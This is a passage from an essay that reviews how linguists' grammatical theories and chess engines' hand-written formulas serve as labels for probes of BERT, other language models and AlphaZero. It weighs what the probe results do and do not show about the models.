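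Hong and colleagues found that when a model and a domain expert disagreed, the model's builder tended to decide which was wrong, relying on the builder's own sense of the correct answer. A builder who thinks the expert is mistaken may work on a better explanation for the expert, while one who thinks the model is mistaken will change the model. When checking a probe, it helps to know who decided, because the expert's apparent agreement with the final labels is weaker evidence if the builder decided alone.

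The study's account of domain experts is biased because 17 of the 22 interviewees described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers. Most of what it reports about domain experts therefore comes from these builders.

Ayobi and colleagues studied a workshop in which AI researchers explained machine learning to people with type 1 diabetes, who were helping to design tools for managing the condition. They report 18 interviews, but the interviewees they list total 14, of whom eight had diabetes, three were AI researchers and three studied human-computer interaction. To explain reinforcement learning, the AI researchers compared it to training a dog with cookies. One participant pointed out that a cookie is not much of a reward for people with diabetes.

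Another explanation revealed a real disagreement about what counts as an anomaly. The researchers showed participants a graph of someone's blood glucose over time, with a second line marking four anomalies. The participants read such graphs all the time and understood this one, but they did not accept that a high reading was necessarily an anomaly. They considered it part of an ordinary day if they could guess its cause and knew how to deal with it. They wanted to know what the person had been doing, which the graph did not show.

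Ayobi and colleagues classify the explanations as boundary objects of the ideal type. Given the warning from Collins and colleagues, that label seems to add little in the case of the graph. The useful finding is that "anomaly" meant an unusual number to one group and an unexplained number to the other. A probe trained on the researchers' four marks could learn to detect unusual numbers. Even perfect accuracy on those marks would not show that it had learned to detect unexplained ones, because whether a number is explained depends on meals, exercise and insulin doses that are not in the data.

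## Competing grammatical theories as labels for language models

Linguistics is the oldest large case of experts' concepts being turned into probes, mainly because linguists had labelled their data long before anyone wanted to probe a neural network. The Penn Treebank, which its makers described in 1993, contains tens of thousands of English sentences, many from the Wall Street Journal, with their grammatical structure marked. For about 25 years, engineers used such collections to build parsers, programs that work out the structure of a new sentence.

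A parser and a syntactic probe need the same labels. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell remark that the two differ mainly in the researcher's goal. Researchers build a parser to get the best possible score. They build a probe to learn what the network's activations contain, so they keep it too simple to work out much by itself.

Some people also belonged to both groups. Computational linguistics has its own conferences and journals, and its researchers often know both grammatical theory and machine learning. Christopher Manning of Stanford, for example, helped to create a scheme for labelling grammatical links in 2006 and a well-known probe for those links in 2019. In 2025 he was one of four researchers who reported that scores on such probes are a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar. His case suggests that training in both fields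 is not enough to prevent mistranslation.

### The structural probe

Many computational linguists describe a sentence as a tree of dependencies, in which every word except one (the root) is linked to its head, the word it depends on. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "store" is right next to "was", but the chef is the one out of food. In the tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four links away.

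Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these tree distances in a network's activations. If words $i$ and $j$ have the activations $h_i$ and $h_j$, their probe computes

$$\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$$

where $B$ is a matrix of weights that stays the same for every sentence. Training adjusts $B$ until this squared distance comes as close as possible to the number of links between the two words, over all pairs of words in the training sentences.

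Squared distances suit trees well because each link can run at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras the squares add up along the path. If the probe places "was" at (0,0,0), "chef" at (1,0,0), "ran" at (1,1,0) and "to" at (1,1,1), the squared distances from "was" to the other three words are 1, 2 and 3, which equal the numbers of links.

Hewitt and Manning recovered a tree by linking all the words of a sentence so that the total predicted distance was as small as possible, then counted how many of the correct links this produced. A second probe predicted each word's distance from the root, which shows which end of a link is the head. On the best layer of BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, the first probe recovered 82.5 percent of the links. Linking each word to its neighbour recovered 48.9 percent. A version of the older model ELMo with an untrained, random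 layer in place of its trained ones reached 59.8 percent, so most of the improvement over that score came from what the models had learned. The probe needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in BERT-large.

Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that the models' geometry contains whole syntax trees, although nobody had given the models any trees. Hewitt is more careful in his blog post, where he writes that a probe can show only whether a model encodes something in a form that particular probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

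The trees came from Stanford Dependencies, a 2006 scheme that Manning helped create. Hewitt and Manning wrote that capturing most of this scheme implies an understanding of English syntactic structure. That is a big step from one scheme to syntax in general. They knew that linguists disagree about parts of it, and wrote in a footnote that predicting distances rather than heads helps avoid "somewhat arbitrary decisions", such as whether the preposition or the noun is the head of "from the room".

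Ignoring the direction of the links only partly resolves the disagreement between theories. In "chased from the room", if the noun is the head, "chased" links to "room", and "room" links to "from". If the preposition is the head, "chased" links to "from", and "from" links to "room". "Chased" and "room" are one link apart in the first tree and two in the second, so the probe still has to learn one theory's choice of head.

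### Two ways to draw the same tree

To test how much the choice of grammatical theory matters, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues trained the structural probe twice on the same sentences in 13 languages (*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, 2020). One set of labels followed Universal Dependencies (UD), which links content words such as nouns and verbs directly to one another. The other followed Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which gives prepositions and auxiliary verbs a larger role. In "has chased", the root is "chased" under UD and "has" under SUD.

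Where English uses a preposition such as "from", Finnish often uses a case ending. A tree that links "chased" directly to "room" therefore looks much the same in both languages, which is what UD's designers wanted, while SUD's designers wanted trees to show such differences.

The probe scored higher with UD, by about 4 percentage points on average when it could draw on all of BERT's layers, and by more than 10 in Italian and Japanese. Basque, Turkish and to a lesser extent Finnish were exceptions. Kulmizev and colleagues found that tree height explained most of the gap, so the higher scores are not good evidence that BERT's representations follow UD's analysis over SUD's. SUD trees are taller, with an average of 5.9 links from the root to the furthest word against 4.2 for UD. The more height SUD added in a language, the larger UD's advantage was (a correlation of 0.82). Full parsers built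 on BERT did almost equally well with either scheme, at 89.9 and 89.6 percent, so SUD isn't inherently harder to learn.

Later evidence suggests that part of this is a weakness of the probe. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that structural probes do worse on links deeper in the tree, even when all the labels come from UD. A scheme with shallower trees would then score better without matching what the network does any more closely.

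Joakim Nivre, who co-wrote the 2020 study, also helped create UD. The paper warns against mistaking theory-based annotation for scientific fact, and criticizes many interpretability studies for using UD without mentioning its theoretical assumptions. An engineer who had only downloaded the UD files would have been less likely to think of the comparison or notice that tree height could explain the result.

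### Three theories of who did what to whom

Linguists disagree more about semantic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event. "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary was given a book by John" have different subjects, but in both John is the giver, Mary is the recipient and the book is the thing given. Most linguists accept that roles of some kind exist, but they still debate how many there are and whether they are the same for every verb. Researchers have built a labelled dataset based on each of the competing answers.

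Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, compared three of them:

- *PropBank* numbers the roles. Arg0 is usually whoever acts and Arg1 whatever is acted on, but the meaning of the higher numbers depends on the verb.
- *VerbNet* groups verbs that behave alike grammatically, and gives them about 30 roles with general definitions, such as Agent and Beneficiary.
- *FrameNet* groups words by the kind of situation they describe, called a frame, and each frame has roles of its own. The frame for buying has a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

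Two invented sentences show the difference. They could describe the same sale.

| Sentence | Participant | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary bought a book from John | Mary | Arg0 | Agent | Buyer |
| | a book | Arg1 | Theme | Goods |
| | John | Arg2 | Source | Seller |
| John sold a book to Mary | Mary | Arg2 | Recipient | Buyer |
| | a book | Arg1 | Theme | Goods |
| | John | Arg0 | Agent | Seller |

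FrameNet labels Mary the Buyer whether a sentence says that she bought something or that someone sold it to her. In PropBank and VerbNet, her label changes with the verb, because those schemes assign the agent role to whoever the sentence presents as acting. A probe could therefore get many PropBank labels right by finding the subject of an active verb. To get FrameNet's labels right, it would also have to identify the verb.

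Kuznetsov and Gurevych used about 11,300 English sentences that carried all three sets of labels, so that only the theory varied. In this data PropBank has 5 labels, VerbNet 23 and FrameNet 189. The model was a multilingual version of BERT. For each word, the probe received a weighted average of the activations at all layers,

$$\bar{e} = \gamma \sum_{l} s_l\, e^{l}$$

where $e^l$ is the word's activation at layer $l$, the weights $s_l$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ sets the overall scale. The probe learned the weights during training, so a large $s_l$ means that it relied heavily on layer $l$. It learned one set of weights for the verb and another for the participant. Kuznetsov and Gurevych then compared these with the weights from simpler probes, for example one that identified the word itself and one that identified its grammatical link to its head.

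The English probes had similar accuracy, scoring 96 percent on PropBank, 94 on VerbNet and 92 on FrameNet. For the participant, all three probes also relied mostly on the layers that the grammatical-link probe used.

For the verb, the choice of theory changed the result. The PropBank probe again relied on the layers associated with grammar, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers, which hold information about the word itself. VerbNet's weights extended somewhat further into the grammatical layers than FrameNet's. This is roughly what one would expect, because FrameNet sorts verbs by meaning and VerbNet sorts them by grammatical behaviour, which is related to meaning. A PropBank probe needs less information about the verb, perhaps mainly whether it is active or passive.

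An earlier, widely cited result reported that BERT processes syntax before semantic roles, the order a textbook would follow. Its role labels came from PropBank, which Kuznetsov and Gurevych describe as the scheme most closely tied to syntax. The claim that BERT encodes semantic roles is therefore incomplete unless researchers specify which theory defines the roles, because the evidence points to mostly grammatical information about the verb under one theory and to information about its meaning under another.

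Knowing which theory a set of labels comes from may not be enough to interpret a probe trained on them. In German, the PropBank probe behaved like the VerbNet and FrameNet probes. Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute this to the history of the German corpus, which was first labelled with FrameNet roles. Other researchers later converted these semi-automatically to PropBank's numbered labels, keeping the numbers consistent within each frame, so the PropBank labels still partly reflected FrameNet. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the German data was much smaller and the probes were much less accurate, at 59 to 73 percent. To find it, Kuznetsov and Gurevych had to know how both sets of labels were made, which an ordinary user of the corpus has little reason to look up.

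The weights are also limited as evidence because they show where a probe found useful information, but not where BERT computes who bought the book, or whether it ever does.

### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If structural probes measure a model's grasp of syntax, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and two colleagues, including Manning, tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

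The 2025 study trained three kinds of probe on each model: the 2019 structural probe, a variant that can only rotate and stretch the activation space, and a probe that identifies each word's head. The labels were UD trees for the Penn Treebank. At least for the training data, Stanza, an automatic parser, produced these trees in place of human experts.

For behaviour, they used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one small respect. In one pair, "Many girls insulted themselves" is acceptable and "Many girls insulted herself" is not. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a straight line,

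$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \varepsilon$$

with one data point per model.

A positive slope $\beta_1$ could still mislead, since a generally better model might have both richer activations and better grammar. So they also trained a control probe on a task unrelated to syntax, predicting how far apart two words are in GloVe. GloVe is an older system that gives every word one fixed list of numbers regardless of the sentence. If the control probe predicts grammatical accuracy as well as the syntactic probes do, syntax need not be the explanation for the slope.

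Across BLiMP as a whole, none of the three probes predicted accuracy to a statistically significant degree. The slope was 0.133 (p = 0.117) for the structural probe and zero for the head-finding probe. The probes also did not significantly predict accuracy on subject-verb agreement or on questions with a displaced word, where one would most expect syntax trees to matter.

The exception was agreement between a pronoun and the noun it refers to, as in "girls" and "themselves", where two of the three probes predicted accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because their control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which it should not have done. Their doubt is reasonable given the number of tests, but the effect remained when they added the control to the pronoun analysis.

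With only 32 models, the failure to find a significant correlation does not prove that none exists. The reported slope and p-value imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. A model whose probe score is 10 points higher might therefore do anywhere from slightly worse to 3 points better on BLiMP. Even if the true slope were at the top of that range, a probe score would be a weak basis for judging a model.

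The results within each model are harder to attribute to sample size. For each pair in four difficult sets of sentences, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the relevant link, such as the one between the subject and its verb, and whether the model preferred the correct sentence. On three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 percent of the time for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would. Using another grammatical theory would probably not help much here, because linguists of almost every school connect a verb with its subject.

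The probe may miss links that the model has. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested structural probes on 80,000 constructed sentences, using the activations of BERT-large, Llama 2 and Mistral. The probes tended to link words that are close together. Separating the subject from the verb by a few adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", cut accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", a probe often wrongly linked "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse". The researchers suspect that the errors come from the training data, in which most linked words are neighbours. They also allow that the networks may encode syntax in a curved shape that no linear probe can capture, or may not encode it fully.

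The probes still did much better than the raw activations or a guess based on word order, and it made little difference how predictable the individual words were. So they do pick up something about structure, but they are least reliable on long and nested sentences, the ones linguists use to test whether a speaker has a grammar or only a good sense of which words go together.

### Grammaticality defined by damage

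In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used linguists' labels for testing but not for training. They studied whether a language model distinguishes ungrammatical sentences from merely unlikely ones. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule of English, but people often make that mistake. A grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole may be much rarer.

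Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and from old books and labeled them grammatical. They then damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five words in a row, and labeled the copies ungrammatical. "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his, Nelly?" This definition is crude, since real mistakes seldom look like that and a deletion can leave a correct sentence. When they had a language model check a sample, it classified about 94 percent of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical.

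A linear probe trained on these labels did better than the model's own probabilities at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in three human-designed English test sets. It did worse than the probabilities at separating plausible from implausible sentences when both were grammatical, which is a good sign because a probe for grammar should be bad at detecting plausibility.

The English probe also worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored a randomly chosen acceptable Swedish sentence above a randomly chosen unacceptable one 83 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the model's probabilities. On closely matched pairs of Dutch sentences, however, probabilities did better than the probe in all four models that Wang and colleagues tried.

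This design gives better evidence about the concept than a high score on additional damaged sentences would. The rule that produced the training labels does not refer to agreement or pronouns, so a probe that had learned only to spot the damage in the training sentences should have done badly on the experts' examples. The result is evidence only that the concept can be decoded, since Wang and colleagues did not steer the models.

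### The field in 2026

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, a type that includes BERT and nearly all of its successors. The articles had appeared by July 2025 and contained more than 3,000 separate results.

Most of the studies support the view that the models know a fair amount of syntax. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent recovered the syntactic information they were looking for. Of 140 that looked at internal mechanisms, 79 percent found clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But these figures rest on what each team reported about its own work, and Graichen and colleagues note that successful experiments are more likely to be published. Researchers also disagree about what syntactic knowledge is, and some place negation under reasoning rather than syntax.

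The review supports Agarwal and colleagues with different evidence. When researchers tested what models do, models were good at agreement and worse at phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning, such as which pronoun can refer to whom. Probing studies succeeded about equally often on every topic. If probes measured how well a model handles each part of grammar, their results should have varied too.

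Only 19 percent of the work used interventions, and the rest was purely observational. As an example of an intervention, Graichen and colleagues cite a 2024 study of agreement in the model Gemma 2B, in which pushing the activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones flipped the grammatical number of the verb the model predicted.

The evidence is also narrow. English was the only language in 69 percent of the articles, and 91 percent included it. This matters because, in the dispute between UD and SUD, the answer changed with how much a language relies on small function words. BERT alone accounts for 30 percent of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58 percent. BERT is eight years old and far smaller than current models. It also reads the words on both sides of a gap, while today's chatbots predict each word from the ones before it.

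Probing has become less common, and Graichen and colleagues think criticism of the method is one reason. They single out Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2022. Agarwal and colleagues cite its insistence on careful controls, such as control tasks, and its warning against inferring that a model uses information just because a probe can decode it. In the review's database, the number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023.

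The survey may well have contributed to the sharp drop, but the timing is weak evidence that it did. It had been online since early 2021, and 2022 was the peak year for research on syntax in these models generally. Researchers were also moving from BERT to models like GPT, and the figures 27 and 11 exclude probes of the latter, so part of the drop reflects that move.

### Which trading zone this was

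The inter-language is the arrangement described by Collins and colleagues that best fits the builders of these schemes. Computational linguistics took grammar from linguistics and scoring methods from machine learning, and it trains its own students. Some of its measures, such as the share of correctly attached links, belong to neither field. The predicted drift in meaning and disputes over labels both happened to some degree. UD's trees are designed partly to make languages comparable, and SUD was created because other linguists wanted something else.

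Many users of the labels, by contrast, receive them as a finished product, either by downloading a treebank or by running Stanza to make one. This can go wrong, as it did with the German PropBank labels, where the file's name no longer described its contents. Linguists who join machine learning teams (referred expertise) could catch some of these problems, provided they know the particular corpus and not just the theory.

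Shared training seems to have prevented some errors of definition, though the published evidence for such training is mostly names on papers, which don't show what anyone studied. Hewitt and Manning knew which choices of head were controversial and tried to design around them. Kulmizev and colleagues, and Kuznetsov and Gurevych, knew that rival schemes existed and had the skill to compare them within a year or so of the structural probe's publication. Probably no other field that probe builders have borrowed from had so many competing definitions ready to use as labels.

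Shared training helped less with claims about what a model uses. Knowing that "chef" is the subject of "was" doesn't tell a linguist whether BERT relies on that fact, and six years passed between the structural probe and a test of whether its scores predict behaviour across many models. Shared training may even have made this question easier to overlook, because when the same community writes the grammar, the labels and the probe, a score of 82.5 percent looks like a discovery about syntax, and there is no outsider to ask what the model does with it. But Hewitt raised the problem in a blog post in the same year as the probe, and one of the probe's inventors helped run the later test, which the probe failed.

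Nobody seems to have compared teams that include linguists with teams that don't. Graichen and colleagues have published their database of the 337 articles, so someone could add the researchers' backgrounds to it and count how often each kind of team names its grammatical theory and how often it tests whether the model uses the grammatical information.

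## Chess concepts in AlphaZero, from engine formulas to grandmasters

Chess programmers supplied their concepts to probe builders as code, rather than as labelled examples like the linguists' sentences. For decades, chess programs, known as engines, judged positions with hand-written formulas for things like pawn structure and king safety. A researcher can label 100,000 positions by running one of these formulas on each.

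AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so if a probe finds a human concept in the network, the network didn't copy it from people. Two studies, with five researchers in common, have examined chess concepts in AlphaZero. The first looked in the network for concepts that people had already defined. The second took directions from the network's activations and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

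### Concepts as code

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network reads a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) probed only the network.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues define a concept as any user-written function that turns a position into a number. The function for the "bishop pair", for example, returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a count or a score. The researchers wrote 116 of the functions themselves and took 93 from Stockfish 8, a leading open-source engine. The 93 come from only 13 basic concepts, such as mobility and king safety, because Stockfish scores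 most of them separately for each side and for different phases of the game. The full list is in the researchers' longer 2021 preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

Code labels the same position the same way every time, unlike annotators. But someone still had to translate the player's concept into a rule, and the rule can be narrower than the concept. McGrath and colleagues count a knight fork only when an unpinned knight attacks two pieces worth more than itself. A chess player would also call it a fork if the knight attacked two undefended bishops.

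The published description of a rule can also be wrong. Doubled pawns are two pawns of the same colour on one file (a column of the board), but the preprint's list says "one or more". *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023), which probes Stockfish's own neural network, prints the definition of a bishop pair next to the name for doubled pawns. A club player would spot both mistakes at once, and they are presumably errors in the tables, not the code, but readers need the code to know exactly what a probe learned to predict.

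### What the probes found

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for every concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points during AlphaZero's training. Each layer's activation $z$ contains 16,384 numbers. For a numerical concept the probe is linear, $g(z) = w^\top z + b$, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Training the probe minimises the squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the activation. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from a database of human games and tested it on another 30,000.

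The score for these concepts is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - g)^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c$ is the formula's value for a position and $\bar{c}$ is its average over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts the score is accuracy, rescaled so that coin-tossing gets 0.

A probe can score high even if the network hasn't learned the concept, so the study includes three controls. Probes on the raw board show how much of a concept can be read without the network. Probes on the untrained network show how much of the score comes merely from representing the board as thousands of numbers. Probes trained to predict random numbers always scored zero, so the probes weren't fitting arbitrary labels. The researchers acknowledge that none of these controls can distinguish a concept from another that usually accompanies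 it.

The results were a map for each concept, with layers on one axis and training steps on the other. The probe for Stockfish's total score, the engine's overall evaluation of a position, reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. This means the probe's squared errors added up to less than a quarter of those from guessing the average. Many concepts began to be decodable at around 32,000 steps. Their scores typically rose over about the first ten layers, then levelled off.

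One concept whose score kept rising was whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Recognizing that threat requires considering a move that hasn't been played yet, so the network seems to look ahead a little before the search begins. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, could hardly be decoded. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on weights is part of the reason, since information about pawns may be spread over many squares. A low score is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks a concept.

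The layers of AlphaZero in which material, the balance of pieces on the board, is easiest to decode depend on the formula used to calculate it. The researchers' own formula gives a pawn 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. In the trained network, the difference between the two sides' totals became easier to decode with depth. Stockfish's formula, which adjusts the values to the position, gave a score that was easiest to decode in an early layer and much harder in later ones, perhaps because the network had used the information and dropped it, or had stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

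McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05 percent of test positions, about 15, where the probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe gave White a higher score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

They think the two programs divide the work differently. Stockfish's search automatically looks further ahead in the middle of an exchange of pieces, so its formula can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. This is a hypothesis, but the pattern is too regular to be noise, and the preprint reports that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training step they tried. Looking at a probe's worst errors takes little effort, and here it revealed a specific disagreement between the network and the source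 of the labels.

### Whose king safety?

King safety was among the concepts that became decodable. Stockfish 8 scores it by the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king, how well pawns shelter the king, and several penalties, such as one for a king on a side of the board without pawns. Pálsson and Björnsson describe such functions as hand-crafted, with some automatic tuning. Programmers wrote them to help an engine win games, and could leave out anything the engine's search would find anyway.

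Chess programming also no longer relies on the formula as it once did. Since version 12, Stockfish can evaluate positions with a neural network instead of the sum of its named concepts. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, the change immediately raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by 80 points, enough to score about 61 percent against the previous version. McGrath and colleagues used the older version 8 because a book comparing it with AlphaZero already existed. That was a sensible reason, but it has no bearing on whether version 8 defines king safety well.

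Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, is one of the study's authors. He worked on how AlphaZero plays, and neither version of the study describes him as writing, choosing or checking the concept definitions. The team had versions of AlphaZero from 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps play each other, and gave him 100 games from each of three pairings before he had seen the probing results.

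Kramnik thought that AlphaZero valued the pieces only crudely after 16,000 training steps. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main improvement in king safety in positions where the two sides had unequal forces, and at 128,000 steps AlphaZero seemed much better at judging which attacks would succeed. He also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before long-term positional play, and he chose 10 tactical and 10 positional openings to test this. The 64,000-step version was 365 Elo points stronger than the 32,000-step version in the tactical openings and 343 points stronger in the positional ones. McGrath and colleagues call this difference marginal.

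Kramnik's account partly fits the measurements. McGrath and colleagues used six of Stockfish's concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions at different stages of training. Material mattered early on, while the weight on king safety grew substantially only from 32,000 steps. Since Kramnik hadn't seen these results, the agreement is some evidence that Stockfish's formula for king safety and Kramnik's concept of it have something in common. But threats and mobility grew in importance over the same period, and Kramnik also found the 64,000-step version somewhat stronger at everything, so the agreement is too coarse to single out king safety.

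The first study found king safety as an engine programmer defines it. When Kramnik talked about king safety, he was largely talking about whether an attack would work, which the formula only estimates by counting attackers and defenders. The researchers acknowledge this difference in the preprint, calling the choice of Stockfish "in itself arbitrary" and noting that no grandmaster's assessment is equivalent to its evaluation. Researchers could test how much the difference matters by asking several grandmasters to rate king safety in a few hundred positions, including some where the formula seems wrong to them, and then comparing a probe trained on their ratings with one trained on the formula.

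Stockfish's formulas were what Collins and colleagues call deliverables. The team also included a chess expert, which should have made it easier to catch bad definitions, but as far as the published account shows, he worked on a different part of the project.

### Concepts as lessons

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They call a concept a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps with a task, as knowing what a beak is helps in recognising birds, and it is a unit because it leaves out everything irrelevant. In practice, they test whether another player, human or machine, can learn the concept and use it to solve new problems.

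To find candidates, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search. In any position, the search produces a sequence of moves that AlphaZero prefers, and other sequences that it has explored and judged worse. If AlphaZero prefers a sequence because of some concept, the concept should be more strongly present along that sequence than along the others. For each candidate, the method looks for a concept vector $v$ that solves

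$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^+$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence, $z_t^-$ is the same for a worse sequence, and $T$ is the length of the sequences. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, keeps the vector simple. A vector of zeros satisfies every condition as printed and has the smallest possible norm, so a usable version also needs a minimum gap between the two sides. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something.

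For example, suppose a layer produces only two numbers. Along the preferred sequence they are (2,1) and then (3,1), and along the worse one (1,1) and then (1,2). If the gap must be at least 1 at each step, the vector (1,0) qualifies, with gaps of 1 and 2. The vector (1,1) also qualifies, with gaps of 1 and 1, but its entries add up to 2 rather than 1, so the method chooses (1,0). The real method compares the preferred sequence with several worse ones that branch off at different moves, so fewer vectors fit by chance.

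The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), first tests the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On positions the method hadn't used, the vectors satisfied 92 percent of the conditions for a set of strategic themes from a puzzle collection, and 76 percent for Stockfish's concepts. When the researchers pushed activations along the vector for a theme, AlphaZero's network solved more of that theme's puzzles, and vectors that had done better on the unused positions helped more. This is evidence that the method can find directions the network uses, although the researchers tested steering only on the human themes, not on the new concepts.

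### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Most of the vectors were useless. Some represented familiar ideas, and others applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them first by whether a machine could learn them:

1. They collected positions that satisfy the vector's conditions, which they call prototypes.
2. As a student, they took the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one about the best move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions.
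3. They trained the student to imitate the final AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested how often it chose the final AlphaZero's move on the rest.

Students trained on a concept's prototypes learned much more about it than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

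This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the 20 percent rule for choosing a student, so it may reflect how late AlphaZero learned the relevant moves as much as how hard the concepts were to teach.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. In layer 19, AlphaZero's positions produced activations that varied in 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human ones, even though the raw boards varied slightly less. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of each set. The novelty score is

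$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

where the $u_i^{h}$ are directions from human games, the $u_i^{a}$ are directions from AlphaZero's, and $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the best-fitting weights. A concept passed if AlphaZero's directions rebuilt it better for every number of directions $k$ that they tried. This removed another 27.1 percent of what was left. Of every 1,000 vectors, about 24 survived the first filter and 17 or 18 survived both.

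The novelty filter compares games, which show only part of what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to play it. The filter also relies on AlphaZero's network to represent the positions from both sets of games, including the human ones. Schut and colleagues admit that novelty is partly subjective, since almost any complex new concept will resemble some known general one.

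Their main example supports this. White can develop a bishop directly to a good square, as one of the grandmasters wanted to. AlphaZero first moves it to a different square, where it tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the good one. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a pawn like this is an old trick, as the preprint says, but combining it with a queen sacrifice that helps only in the long run may be new. "Concepts that humans lack" may therefore often mean familiar ideas that AlphaZero applies where a human wouldn't think of them.

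### The grandmaster study

The preprint thanks four players: Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They worked at home, with two hours for each round of solving and one for studying. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words.

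Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles by the researchers' count, which includes the first set twice. The number of different positions was between 24 and 32. Schut and colleagues give these results:

| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

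The article prints +6 for the fourth player, which would fit the score of 7 of 16 that the preprint's percentages imply. Overall, the players solved 25 percent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 percent after it.

Unlike the preprint, the article gives the raw scores, states that the puzzles were randomly assigned to the before and after sets, and breaks the results down by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The preprint calls the work an important first milestone and says that the players improved "notably", while the article more cautiously says the result should be treated only as a proof of concept.

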